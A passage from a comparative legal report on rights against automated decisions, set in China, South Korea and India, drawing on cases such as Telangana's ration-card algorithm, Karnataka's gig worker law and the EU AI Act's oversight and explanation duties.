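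Workers gained more specific promises in April 2026, when the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued guidelines on gig work. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for platforms to let workers know, take part in and choose the rules of their algorithms, and to consult trade unions and workers' representatives on pay, pricing and estimated task times. They also call for regular audits. Uber drivers in Europe are suing over much the same matters, but the Chinese guidelines depend on officials pressing platforms to comply. The only unions to consult belong to the official federation, and China has no independent equivalent of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which backed the Amsterdam cases.

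The PIPL lets regulators fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than the Dutch authority demanded from Uber. The fine was mainly for unlawfully collecting personal data and creating national security risks, not for how Didi's software treated individual drivers.

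Under Article 70 of the PIPL, prosecutors can also sue on the public's behalf when a company violates the rights of many people. So can certain consumer organisations and bodies that the Cyberspace Administration designates. Prosecutors brought similar cases before the law existed. In 2020 prosecutors in Hangzhou sued a video platform whose algorithm had, without guardians' consent, recommended clips containing children's personal information to users who liked watching videos of children. One such user had contacted children through the app and molested three of them. The company settled in 2021, changed its practices and paid 1.5 million yuan. The driver cannot bring a suit of this kind and would depend on prosecutors deciding to pursue a case about closed accounts.

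Companies must also assess the risks before they use personal data for automated decisions. The law does not specify whether the public will see these assessments, according to China Justice Observer. Chinese campaigners could not easily copy the Kenyan cases over missing assessments, because outsiders would struggle to find out whether an assessment existed.

### When the government makes the decision

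Article 33 of the PIPL extends the law to state bodies as well as companies. In *China* (2026), a report on automated decisions in public administration, Peking University professor Wang Xixin concludes that Article 24 therefore binds state bodies too, because no special rule exempts their automated decisions. If a welfare office used software to refuse someone a benefit, that person could in theory demand an explanation and reject the decision. The 2025 article *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* argues for using the right to reject against public authorities, but describes the provision as crudely drafted and too rigid for that purpose.

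Chinese authorities use algorithms in policing, the courts, public health and financial regulation, though nobody has measured how many decisions they automate. Wang Xixin reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision. This probably doesn't mean that the authorities always follow the law, given what happened in the central province of Henan in 2022.

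During the pandemic, local governments worked with technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to build health codes. Each person's phone showed a green, yellow or red code based on their supposed risk of infection, and a red code could keep them off trains and out of buildings. When depositors caught up in a banking fraud in Henan planned to protest, officials turned their codes red, which kept them away from the demonstrations. An official inquiry in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later counted 1,317 depositors whose codes had changed.

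The news caused an outcry online. Wang Xixin writes that the authorities ultimately demoted only a few low-ranking officials, which left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state. The party and government imposed the sanctions internally, and no court ruled on whether the officials had broken the law.

Article 24 would have been an awkward basis for a claim by the depositors. The right to reject would probably not have applied, because officials had picked the targets themselves and software did not make the decision alone. A right to an explanation might have been more useful, since officials could not honestly have given a medical reason for the red codes, but the explanation would have had to come within hours. The affair is therefore better evidence about whether data protection law restrains the Chinese government than about how Article 24 works.

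It also fits Kahn-Freund's view that a rule depends on the distribution of power around it. In Kenya, the Katiba Institute could sue to stop an identity scheme even though the government held none of the institute's data. A Chinese group could have sued for the depositors under Article 70 only if it was a consumer organisation recognised by law or had been chosen by the Cyberspace Administration.

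## South Korea: a rewritten rule with detailed instructions

Chinese law lets the driver reject an automated decision without specifying what the company must do next, whereas South Korean law gives the company a list of steps and a deadline. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse some decisions made by a "completely automated system" and ask for an explanation or review of many more. The article's main weakness is that the driver loses the right to refuse if the decision is based on her consent or her contract, and a ride-hailing company would normally rely on one of the two.

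### Refusal, explanation and review

The English text in KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act*, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, lets a person file "an objection" to an automated decision. The Korean text, which the law firm Hwawoo summarises, uses a stronger word that means "refuse". Together with its enforcement decree, a government regulation that fills in the details, the article lets the driver make three requests:

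| Request | When she can make it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The decision significantly affects her rights or duties, and no exclusion applies | Stop applying the decision, or have a person process the case again |
| Explanation | The decision affects her rights or duties | Explain the result, the main data and criteria, and the procedure |
| Review | The decision affects her rights or duties | Consider her comments or extra data, and tell her whether they changed anything |

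All three require a fully automated decision. The data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), applies much the same test of meaningful human involvement as its European counterparts. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the rule also doesn't apply if a company's software only makes a recommendation and the user makes the final choice. A ride-hailing company could therefore argue that offering a driver a ride she can decline is not an automated decision, although the software still determines which rides she sees.

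The article does not cover automatic decisions that administrative authorities make under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration, whereas Argentina's rule does cover administrative decisions. In South Korea, people must challenge these decisions under administrative law, so the article excludes many of the claims against the state that Kahn-Freund expected to be less successful.

### When the driver cannot refuse

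The right to refuse does not apply if the decision is based on the person's consent, a legal provision or obligation, or contractual necessity. These grounds resemble the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, but they have a different effect. In Europe, a company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention. In South Korea, the duty to have a person reprocess the case arises only after a valid refusal, so an exclusion removes that duty too.

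The driver could still get an explanation and a review. Under the regulator's draft standards of May 2024, as Hwawoo describes them, a company that receives a request for review must add or correct the relevant data and process the case again. If she showed that a flooded road had caused her detour, the company would have to consider that. But it could run the new information through the same software, because the rules expressly require human involvement only when someone refuses an automated decision.

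The exclusion may not apply to her. According to Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024), the exclusion applies if the company clearly informed people in advance, through a consent form, a contract or an explicit legal provision, that it would make automated decisions. If her contract mentioned only "fraud prevention", she could argue that the company hadn't clearly told her this. She could also argue that the company can perform its contract with her without letting software close accounts on its own.

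Clear notice does not guarantee that people understand what they are giving up. In a PIPC survey for 2022, 62.2% of the public did not read privacy notices in detail. The PIPC now wants companies to ask for consent less often, according to 최 (2026), *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표*. Of the 1,333 participants in its online discussion, 88% said they had seen repeated consent become a formality. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the public.

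The PIPC plans to announce its reform in December 2026 and then seek legislation that would let companies rely more on legal grounds other than consent for ordinary data. The driver still could not refuse if her company replaced consent with contractual necessity, but she could if it relied on its "legitimate interests", another ground in the Act, because that ground is not among the exclusions.

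### What the company must do

KLRI's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* sets out the procedure, which would work roughly like this for the driver:

1. Before anyone complains, the company publishes on its website that it makes automated decisions, why, and about whom. It also lists the main types of data, how they relate to the decision, and how people can refuse it or ask for an explanation.
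2. The driver sends her request. The procedure must be no harder than the one the company used to collect her data, so if she signed up through the app, she should normally be able to use the app. She can also authorise someone else to make the request, such as a union official.
3. If she validly refuses the decision, the company stops applying it or has a person process the case again. If she asks for an explanation, the company tells her which main types of data it used and how they affected the result.
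4. The company replies in writing within 30 days. It can extend this period twice, by up to 30 days each time, if it has a justifiable reason and tells her what it is.
5. If the company turns down her request, it must give its grounds in writing. It must also have a procedure for objecting to the denial.

The deadline can be extended twice, so the driver could wait 90 days for an answer, and the decree does not expressly require the company to reopen her account in the meantime. The GDPR's general deadline for answering requests is similar, at one month plus a possible two more.

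A company can also deny a request for a good reason, such as a risk of unfairly harming someone else's life, body or property. Under the draft standards, companies were to weigh the harm that granting the request would cause against the interests at stake. A company that suspects fraud will probably say that its passengers are at risk, much as Brazilian platforms can when they suspend a driver without notice. But it has to put its reason in writing, and the driver can then challenge it.

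The final standards followed in September 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that they cover when a decision counts as automated, when its effects are significant, and when a company may restrict refusals or take more time. The PIPC adopted a practical guide on 26 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making*. Baker McKenzie reports that the guide contains worked examples, sample statements and self-assessment tables. A small company without a privacy lawyer will find it much easier to adapt a sample statement than to work out what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. The guide is less useful in a lawsuit, because it is uncertain how much weight Korean courts will give a regulator's guidance.

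### Job applicants and the word "system"

Korean legal scholars have compared Article 37-2 with Article 22 and find the Korean rule weaker in some respects on each of three points: its format as a right rather than a prohibition, its target, and the content of the explanation.

The problem with the target comes from the phrase "completely automated system". Article 22 of the GDPR refers instead to a decision based solely on automated processing. The Korean phrase comes from the 2021 law on public administration, whose drafters borrowed the idea from a German provision on fully automated administrative acts. They added the word "system", which the German provision does not use, and it ended up in a rule otherwise inspired by the GDPR.

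This could matter to job applicants. Suppose software rejects half the applicants after a recorded interview, and managers choose among the rest. No human assesses the rejected applicants, but the recruitment system as a whole is only partly automated. Under the official commentary on the public administration law, a partly automated system does not qualify. The PIPC's 2024 guidance, however, treats a rejection based only on an AI interview as fully automated, whatever happens to the other candidates.

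The scholars support the aim but doubt that the text allows this reading, because it would turn every stage of a process into a separate system. Their objection seems too strict. The article defines an automated decision as one made *with* a completely automated system, and interview software that rejects people without human involvement fits that description fairly well.

A second obstacle, which may be harder to overcome, is that the Korean right to refuse requires a significant effect on a "right or duty", while Article 22 also covers serious practical effects. A job applicant usually has no right to the job. The applicant may still have an argument, because the PIPC's criteria include whether the decision concerns fundamental rights, deprives someone of a right, restricts them over a long period or is hard to reverse. The driver is in a better position because closing her account ends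 her existing contractual rights.

In a 2023 study by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, 62% of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and 20% relied on it alone to screen documents. In 2025, 396 of the 500 largest companies answered a government survey, according to Economist Korea's *Now AI is choosing people*. Of those, 86.7% used AI somewhere in human resources, officially or not. Only 163 had adopted it officially, just over half of them for recruitment. The surveys do not show how often software rejected applicants without a person looking at their applications.

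### What an explanation must contain

South Korea wrote a right to an explanation into its statute while European lawyers were still debating whether the GDPR contained one. The decree requires an explanation of the individual decision, including the result and the influence of the main types of data. A general description of the software is enough only if the decision had no significant effect. The CJEU reached a comparable position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, so the two laws are now closer on this point than when Article 37-2 took effect.

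The scholars' main criticism is that a company may struggle to identify the "major" criteria behind one result from a large AI model, because the model has so many interacting parts. A credit score, by contrast, may depend on a few known factors. The scholars also argue that the decree does not make clear what the explanation is for, and propose that the explanation should give people enough information to contest the decision. By that standard, the driver would need to know which trips looked irregular and why. A statement that "location data" had a strong influence would name a main type of data, as the decree requires, but would not help her answer the accusation.

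If she sues for damages, another part of the Act may get her more. The company has to prove that it did not break the law intentionally or negligently. The court can also order the company to hand over data needed to prove the damage or calculate its amount, including trade secrets if they are absolutely necessary. If the company refuses without good cause, the court may accept her claims about the data as true. These powers concern the damage she suffered, so her lawyer would have to persuade the court that they also cover the records behind the fraud finding.

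### Credit scores under a separate law

Credit decisions mostly fall outside Article 37-2. South Korea had already covered them in 2020 by adding Article 36-2 to the Credit Information Act. Baker McKenzie explains that this article takes precedence when a company evaluates someone's credit entirely by computer. Article 36-2 lets people request an explanation, submit information in their favour, and ask the company to correct or delete data or recalculate the result. The company can refuse if granting the request would make it difficult to start or continue the financial relationship.

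The Financial Services Commission enforces the credit law, while the PIPC enforces Article 37-2. This leaves the PIPC with hiring, platform account closures and other fields where Korean companies and regulators have less experience explaining automated decisions.

The credit figures are the best available evidence of whether Koreans use such rights. The National Assembly Research Service counted 36,224 requests to credit bureaus for an explanation between 2018 and the first half of 2022. People typically wanted to know why their rating had fallen, how to improve it, or why two bureaus had rated them differently. The count begins before Article 36-2 existed, so not all of the requests can be attributed to it.

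The scholars stress that the requests amounted to less than 1% of the roughly 3.8 million times people looked up their scores. That share is a poor measure of whether the right has failed, because most people who check a score have no complaint about it. About 8,000 requests a year is a lot for a right of this kind, though nobody appears to have measured how many of the answers were useful.

### Whether a prohibition would protect people better

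The scholars read Article 37-2 as a right that people must invoke, and the text supports this reading. The European authorities had argued that Article 22 must be a prohibition partly because it would make no sense for someone to consent to a decision and also object to it. In South Korea, the consent covers the collection and use of data, so a person can give it and still object to a later automated decision.

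They share Djeffal's worry about rights that depend on individual objections, and conclude that a general prohibition would protect people better. AI systems can also decide too quickly for people to object in time, and the person who objects carries the burden of proof. In their example, a company copies data from public websites without asking the people concerned for consent. A prohibition would protect these people even if they never learned that software had assessed them.

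A precise right is arguably easier to use than a broad ban. A company employee who receives a refusal under the Korean decree knows what to do and by when, while a European company first has to decide whether Article 22 applies. The credit figures give this view some support, since people do ask for explanations when they can see the score and know which company produced it. The duty to publish information on a website also helps address hidden automation, and the PIPC can check a website without waiting for a complaint.

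But these advantages depend on people knowing their rights. Digital Today reported that only 37.4% of adults in the PIPC's 2025 survey said they knew about rights such as access, correction and deletion. Article 37-2 is newer and more complicated than any of those. The scholars' case for a prohibition is convincing where people don't know that a company has assessed them.

The exclusions matter more to the driver than the choice between a right and a prohibition. A Korean prohibition with the same exclusions would not help her either if the company could rely on her contract. She would gain more from an amendment that kept the duty of human intervention when a company relies on a contract, as Article 22 does, and the detailed procedure could stay as it is.

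### The adequacy decision came first

The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision for South Korea on 17 December 2021. The National Assembly did not pass the amendment containing Article 37-2 until 27 February 2023, and the article took effect more than a year later. South Korea had only the credit provision when the Commission made its decision, so, like Japan in 2019, it obtained free data flows from Europe without a general rule on automated decisions.

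Adequacy is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for adopting the article, though it may have played some part. The amendment began as a government bill that Korean scholars were already criticising in 2022, so officials may have worked on it while the Commission was assessing the country's law. A government may also want to stay close to European law to keep an adequacy decision it already has.

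The amendment had the broader stated aims of making data easier to use, strengthening people's rights and ensuring compatibility with global rules, according to Legal 500 (2023). Kim Yeon-jin, a PIPC researcher writing in a personal capacity in 2023, was concerned that the growth of profiling and automated decisions would weaken people's control over their data. South Korea's Constitutional Court had recognised that control as a constitutional right in 2005, long before the GDPR. As in Brazil, legislators also had a model in their own credit law. Chambers' *Second major amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act* mentions that law alongside the GDPR as an earlier source of similar rights.

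### The record since March 2024

A search of Korean news and two Korean web searches, one on penalties under Article 37-2 and one on inspections of AI hiring, found no order, fine or judgment that applies the article. The searches did not cover court databases or look specifically for cases on platform work or suspended accounts, so they may have missed some. They would also have missed complaints that the PIPC or a company settled privately.

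Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists the PIPC's key actions from 2024 and 2025, which concern leaked data, transfers abroad and a website operator that refused to cooperate with an investigation, but not automated decisions. The PIPC does follow up on its orders. In December 2025 it announced that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 corrective measures due in the first half of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025).

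The lack of cases is therefore hard to blame on an inactive regulator. The article is less than three years old, companies can avoid refusals by relying on consent or a contract, and some may be following the published steps. South Korea should be a good test of Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard's hypothesis, since it rewrote the rule and its credit law already included similar rights. No one can tell whether this has made a difference until there are some complaints or judgments.

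A company risks little money by ignoring a single request. Hwawoo puts the maximum fine for violating these rights at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. In August 2025 the PIPC imposed a penalty about 4,500 times as large on a telecommunications company that had leaked the data of more than 23 million people. More serious violations of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of its total revenue. An AI law in force since January 2026 adds separate duties for high-impact systems, including those used in hiring.

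Drivers would have more influence as a group. The Act does not allow class actions for damages, but groups of at least 50 people whose rights a company has infringed can apply for collective mediation. If the company refuses to take part or rejects the outcome, certain consumer and civic organisations can ask a court to stop the infringement. An injunction could change how the company handles every closed account, which a single driver's request would not do.

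## India: a data protection law without the rule

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* has no rule on automated decisions, though it has much in common with the GDPR, including provisions on consent, access and correction and a board that hears complaints. If software closes the driver's account, the Act does not entitle her to an explanation or a review. Indians have challenged these decisions under constitutional and welfare law, and some states have passed labour laws that cover such decisions. India is therefore a useful test of whether people need a copy of Article 22.

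### What the Act offers instead

Section 8(3) comes closest to a rule on automated decisions. If an organisation is likely to use personal data for a decision that affects someone, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. The duty applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. But, like a habeas data action in Argentina, it helps the driver mainly if the app's records of her trips are wrong.

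Even this may not apply to her. The Act exempts organisations from most of its duties and all of its individual rights when they process data to prevent or detect an offence, and a company that accuses her of fraud will probably rely on that exemption. Her rights to access and correction also apply only if she consented to the use of her data. The Act's complaints board can fine the company, but the money goes to the government. Most of these provisions take effect only in May 2027.

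The government issued detailed Rules in November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau. The Rules did not add the missing right. A summary by the Ministry of Electronics & IT lists rights to access, correct, update and erase data, and to nominate someone else to exercise these rights. Lokmat Times reports that the Rules also require some organisations to carry out yearly impact assessments and verify the safety of their algorithmic tools. These duties apply only to organisations the government designates as "significant", and they do not entitle the driver to request anything.

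### Why the drafters left the right out

In 2018 a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, considered a right against automated decisions and decided to leave it out of India's first draft data protection bill. The committee accepted that such decisions can discriminate, but thought an individual right was a poor way to prevent this. It preferred to make organisations build safeguards into their systems in advance. People could still go to court if those safeguards failed.

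The argument has some merit, because bias may show up only across many cases, as it did in the South African medical scheme. But software can also ruin someone through an ordinary mistake, such as confusing two people with similar names. A check for discrimination could easily miss such a mistake, and the person affected is often the first to notice it.

Later drafts kept parts of the committee's alternative. The 2019 bill counted losing a service or benefit because of an evaluative decision as a harm, and in 2021 a parliamentary committee wanted organisations to publish information about the fairness of their algorithms. The government withdrew the bill in 2022, and the shorter Act of 2023 contains neither provision. India thus rejected the individual right and then dropped much of what was meant to replace it. The government describes the Act as simple and accessible. That aim may explain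 the Act's length, but it is a weak reason to leave people without a review.

### How Samagra Vedika matched records

The southern state of Telangana shows what can happen without such a right. India's food security law promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of the population, and families in Telangana need a ration card to get it. To qualify, they must earn less than a set income and not own a car or a business. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and documents. In 2016 the state gave officials Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

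The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes how this technique, called entity resolution, generally works:

1. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that clearly do not match and groups those that might.
2. It compares details such as name, address and date of birth, and scores how likely each pair is to refer to the same person.
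3. It links the records that it judges to belong together.

If the linked records include a car, the system marks the family as ineligible. A looser matching standard catches more fraud but also wrongly links more poor families to strangers' cars. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the investigation that governments have an incentive to accept such mistakes because they must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

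Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. The state rejected her renewal application in 2021 because the software had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity helped her trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials then accepted that the match was wrong but said her family earned too much. The investigation found that this was also untrue.

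A copy of Article 22 might not have covered Bee's case. Officials could overrule Samagra Vedika if they gave reasons and evidence, so the state could argue that a person made every decision. Bee's lawyer could reply that officials had to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it, and so usually followed it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, that argument might succeed in Europe, but she would need evidence of how often officials overruled the system. Human review alone would not have solved her problem either, since officials reconsidered her case and found another reason to refuse her.

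### The order to check 1.9 million cards

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. The count begins two years before the state introduced its Samagra Vedika software, so the software was not responsible for all of these decisions. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in a public interest suit, which lets someone sue on behalf of people who cannot easily do so themselves. The state's High Court dismissed the suit in March 2021, saying it could not grant relief because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown.

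The Supreme Court of India took a different view on 27 April 2022. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, two judges ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, and to consider cardholders' objections without undue delay. The state's most senior civil servant also had to explain what checks had taken place before the cancellations.

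The order records a complaint that the state cancelled the cards "without giving any opportunity of hearing". This is a claim about natural justice, the principle that an authority must hear people before it takes something away from them. The order does not cite a statute or mention an algorithm, although Masood's lawyer had also argued that a computer algorithm was behind the cancellations and that they violated India's leading privacy judgment, according to The News Minute. At the hearing, the judges asked how the state could deprive people of a "statutory right" to rations, Deccan Herald reported. One judge told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022).

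This approach had an advantage over Article 22. Nobody had to prove how much the software had contributed, because the state owed families a hearing regardless. The order also covered 1.9 million cards, whereas a data protection complaint might have dealt with one.

The Court had ordered checks on every card, but by July 2022 the state had received applications for verification for only about a quarter of them, 491,899 in all. It had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The investigation treats this as the minimum share of wrongful cancellations. The true share could be lower, because families who had lost their cards by mistake were probably more likely to apply, or higher, because the state was judging its own earlier decisions.

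Individual lawsuits were slow too. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found two women eligible for rations, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective. One was Maher Bee, whose family the system had also linked to a car, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after losing her card. That month *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (The South First, 2024) reported that the state was using the same technology to assess new applications.

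A later change of policy may have helped more families than the courts did. The state approved 369,095 new cards and rejected 16,391 applications in roughly the first half of 2025, according to Sistla Dakshina Murthy (2025) in *Telangana*. These figures do not show how many of the families had previously lost a card.

Nobody outside the government and its contractor has been able to test the software. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex, the company that built the software, had rights over the code. Amnesty abandoned an audit because it couldn't get access. Other states have built similar systems. In Haryana, an algorithm listed several thousand living people as dead, and the government stopped their pensions, the Pulitzer Center reported.

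### Karnataka's platform work law

The driver's best protection comes from labour law. In Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, the *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* creates a welfare fund for platform workers and regulates the software that manages them. Telangana followed with the *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act* (2026), which copies many of its provisions but takes effect only when the government sets a date. The Telangana Act covers private platforms and does not apply to Samagra Vedika.

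| | GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Karnataka, 2025 | Telangana, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Must play no meaningful part | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Notice before an account closes | None | 14 days, with written reasons | Seven days, with written reasons and after an enquiry |
| Immediate closure | No separate rule | Cases of bodily harm | A foreseen physical or mental threat to a customer |
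| Information about the software | Meaningful information about its logic | How to ask about its parameters | How to ask about the system |
| Notice of changes to the software | None | None | 14 days, if the change is material |

Karnataka's Act covers systems that decide "with or without human intervention", so it still applies if a company adds an employee who approves whatever the software proposes. The Act also treats blocking a worker's account, even briefly, as termination, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling a closure a temporary suspension.

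The Karnataka Act's definition of a platform closely follows the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which also regulates automated monitoring and decisions. Karnataka borrowed from European labour law even though India had rejected the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions. The Act leaves out one of the directive's strongest provisions, which requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account.

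Karnataka also weakened its own draft. The 2024 version would have required platforms to tell workers how automated systems affected their working conditions, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill*. The final Act only requires platforms to tell workers how to ask for this information. The Act's Rules partly restore the original duty by requiring platforms to answer within five working days, according to Legality Simplified's *Karnataka Issues Final Rules for Platform-Based Gig Workers, 2025*.

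The driver's main difficulty is the accusation of fraud. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) explains that the Rules also allow immediate termination for certain crimes and for "material and financial fraud". She could argue that rules cannot widen an exception that the Act limits to bodily harm. She could also point out that the Act's exception removes only the 14 days' notice, so the company still owes her reasons and a fair hearing.

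If the company closes her account anyway, she can complain to a committee inside the company. The South First's *Karnataka Platform-Based Gig Workers Act, 2025 rules notified* (2026) reports that the committee includes at least three experienced gig workers alongside a president and two administrative staff. She has only seven working days to complain, and the committee has 15 to decide. She can then appeal to a state welfare board, whose decision is final. The committee is a more demanding form of human review than Article 22 requires, because some of its members do the same work as she does. But the penalties are small, at no more than 5,000 rupees (about $55) for a first violation and 100,000 rupees for later ones.

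A news search found no case in which a worker relied on the rules about termination or automated systems. The welfare board did not exist until January 2026, according to The Quint. In June 2026, companies including the delivery firms Swiggy and Zepto asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down the board, the Rules and the demands for welfare fees. They argued that the state law conflicts with India's national Social Security Code, according to Siddesh M S in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act*.

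On 3 July the court refused to suspend the Act and ordered the companies to deposit the fees with the court (James 2026, *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Stay State Gig Workers Act*). In return, the state may not take coercive action against them under the Act for now (Siddesh M S, *Gig Workers Act*). Uber has brought its own challenge, and the court issued notice on it on 28 July (James 2026, *Now Uber Moves Karnataka High Court Challenging State's Gig Workers Welfare Act*). The dispute is mainly about money, but if the companies win, the driver could lose her right to a hearing as well as the welfare fund.

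### What a copied article would have added

Whether another law can substitute for Article 22 depends on whom the decision affects. For the driver in Bengaluru, a copy of Article 22 would add little to what Karnataka already promises, apart from clearer information about the software's logic. If Karnataka's law survives and the committees do their job, India will be good evidence that a country can protect platform workers without the European rule.

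Karnataka's Act, however, covers only platform workers. It does not help people when a lender's software refuses them a loan or an employer's software rejects them for a job, nor does it help drivers in states without such a law. Article 22 covers all of these people if the decision is solely automated.

Families who lose a benefit can rely on natural justice, which is in some ways stronger than Article 22. But Masood needed two years and an appeal to the Supreme Court to get an order, and most families cannot bring such a case. Brazilian drivers can take a company to a small-claims court without a lawyer. An Indian version of the rule would have helped Bismillah Bee most if it had made the state tell her in 2021 which car it thought her husband owned, and had let her take the registration papers to someone independent of the officials who refused her. European law requires something close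 to that disclosure, but independent review goes beyond Article 22, which lets the organisation that made the decision also review it.

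## What the record implies for exporting AI oversight rules

A country that wants to limit important decisions made with software can now borrow from AI law as well as data protection law. The main model is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to how much harm an AI system could do. It includes requirements that Article 22 of the GDPR lacks, such as checks on software before anyone uses it. But the EU has postponed the most relevant duties and is rewriting Article 22, so a government that copies either text now may end up with a version the EU has dropped.

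### What other countries can copy

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and ending a worker's contract. The provider, usually the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose people with the training and authority to oversee it.

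Fraud software that leads a ride-hailing company to close drivers' accounts would probably be on the list. Someone at the company would have to be able to overrule it, but Article 14 does not give the driver a right to have that person review her case.

Article 86 gives her the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "solely" does not appear in Article 86, so she keeps this right even if a manager approved the closure. Under the GDPR, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal left people in that position without an explanation.

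But Article 86 does not entitle her to a review. A country that copied only the AI Act would let her find out why she lost her account without giving her a way to get it back. The Act also covers only AI, while Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data. A company could therefore argue that software following fixed rules written by its staff falls outside the Act.

The Council of Europe offers a third model, a framework convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and Argentina, Uruguay and Japan took part in the negotiations. Parties must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed", and can complain to an authority. But each state may choose how to deal with private companies, so joining would not necessarily give the driver a way to challenge the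 app.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 86 | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Controller | Provider and deployer | Deployer | The state |
| Decisions a person makes on software's advice | Mostly outside | Covered | Covered | Covered if AI substantially informed them |
| What the driver can demand | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Nothing herself | An explanation | Whatever her country's law provides |

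The EU had planned to apply most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026. It then passed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains.

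The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, and the original timetable applied it from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the concept of a high-risk system, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as the ones that define the legal framework for such systems. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027, though a claimant could reply that the list of high-risk systems is already part of the Act.

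The amendment loosened the law, but from 2 December 2026 it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A legislature working from the 2024 text would miss both the bans and the delay.

### Rights to invoke and duties before use

A country needs different institutions for Article 14 and Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The human oversight duties in Article 14 apply before the software has flagged anyone, while Article 86 has no effect until somebody asks for an explanation.

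A person can use a right against an automated decision only if she knows that software was involved and has a court or regulator she can afford to use. She may also need a union or campaign group that can keep a case going for years. Brazil's small-claims courts help explain why people there have used the right to a review even though the regulator has not yet issued rules on it. In Kenya the regulator is active, but rejected borrowers seldom have reason to suspect that they have such a right.

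Duties that apply before a system is used require an authority that can read technical documents, test systems and keep unsafe ones off the market. The EU relies on market surveillance authorities, which received their powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report notes that enforcement can start in practice only once member states have set up these authorities. Providers also need technical standards that turn phrases such as "effective oversight" into requirements that engineers can implement and inspectors can check. The postponement is meant to give the European standards committee time to publish those standards.

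The EU has needed an extra 16 months to prepare a system it designed for itself. Chile could not open its data protection agency on time, and Brazil's regulator is still working on the 2018 law. Copying the EU's duties for high-risk AI would give agencies like these much more work.

Some duties are easier to enforce than others. Kenyan judges stopped two identity schemes because the government had not assessed the risks, and they could establish that without anyone inspecting the software. A country could also require multinational companies to hand over the technical documents they prepare for the EU. This would take the companies little extra work, but it would not work for a local lender that has never sold anything in Europe.

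Testing a system before use and hearing from the people it affects cannot fully replace each other. Testing might have shown that Samagra Vedika, the Telangana welfare system, linked too many poor families to strangers' cars. But Bismillah Bee needed someone to listen to her, because she knew that her husband pulled a rickshaw and did not own a car, and a test of error rates would not have shown that.

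### What Brazil took from the AI Act

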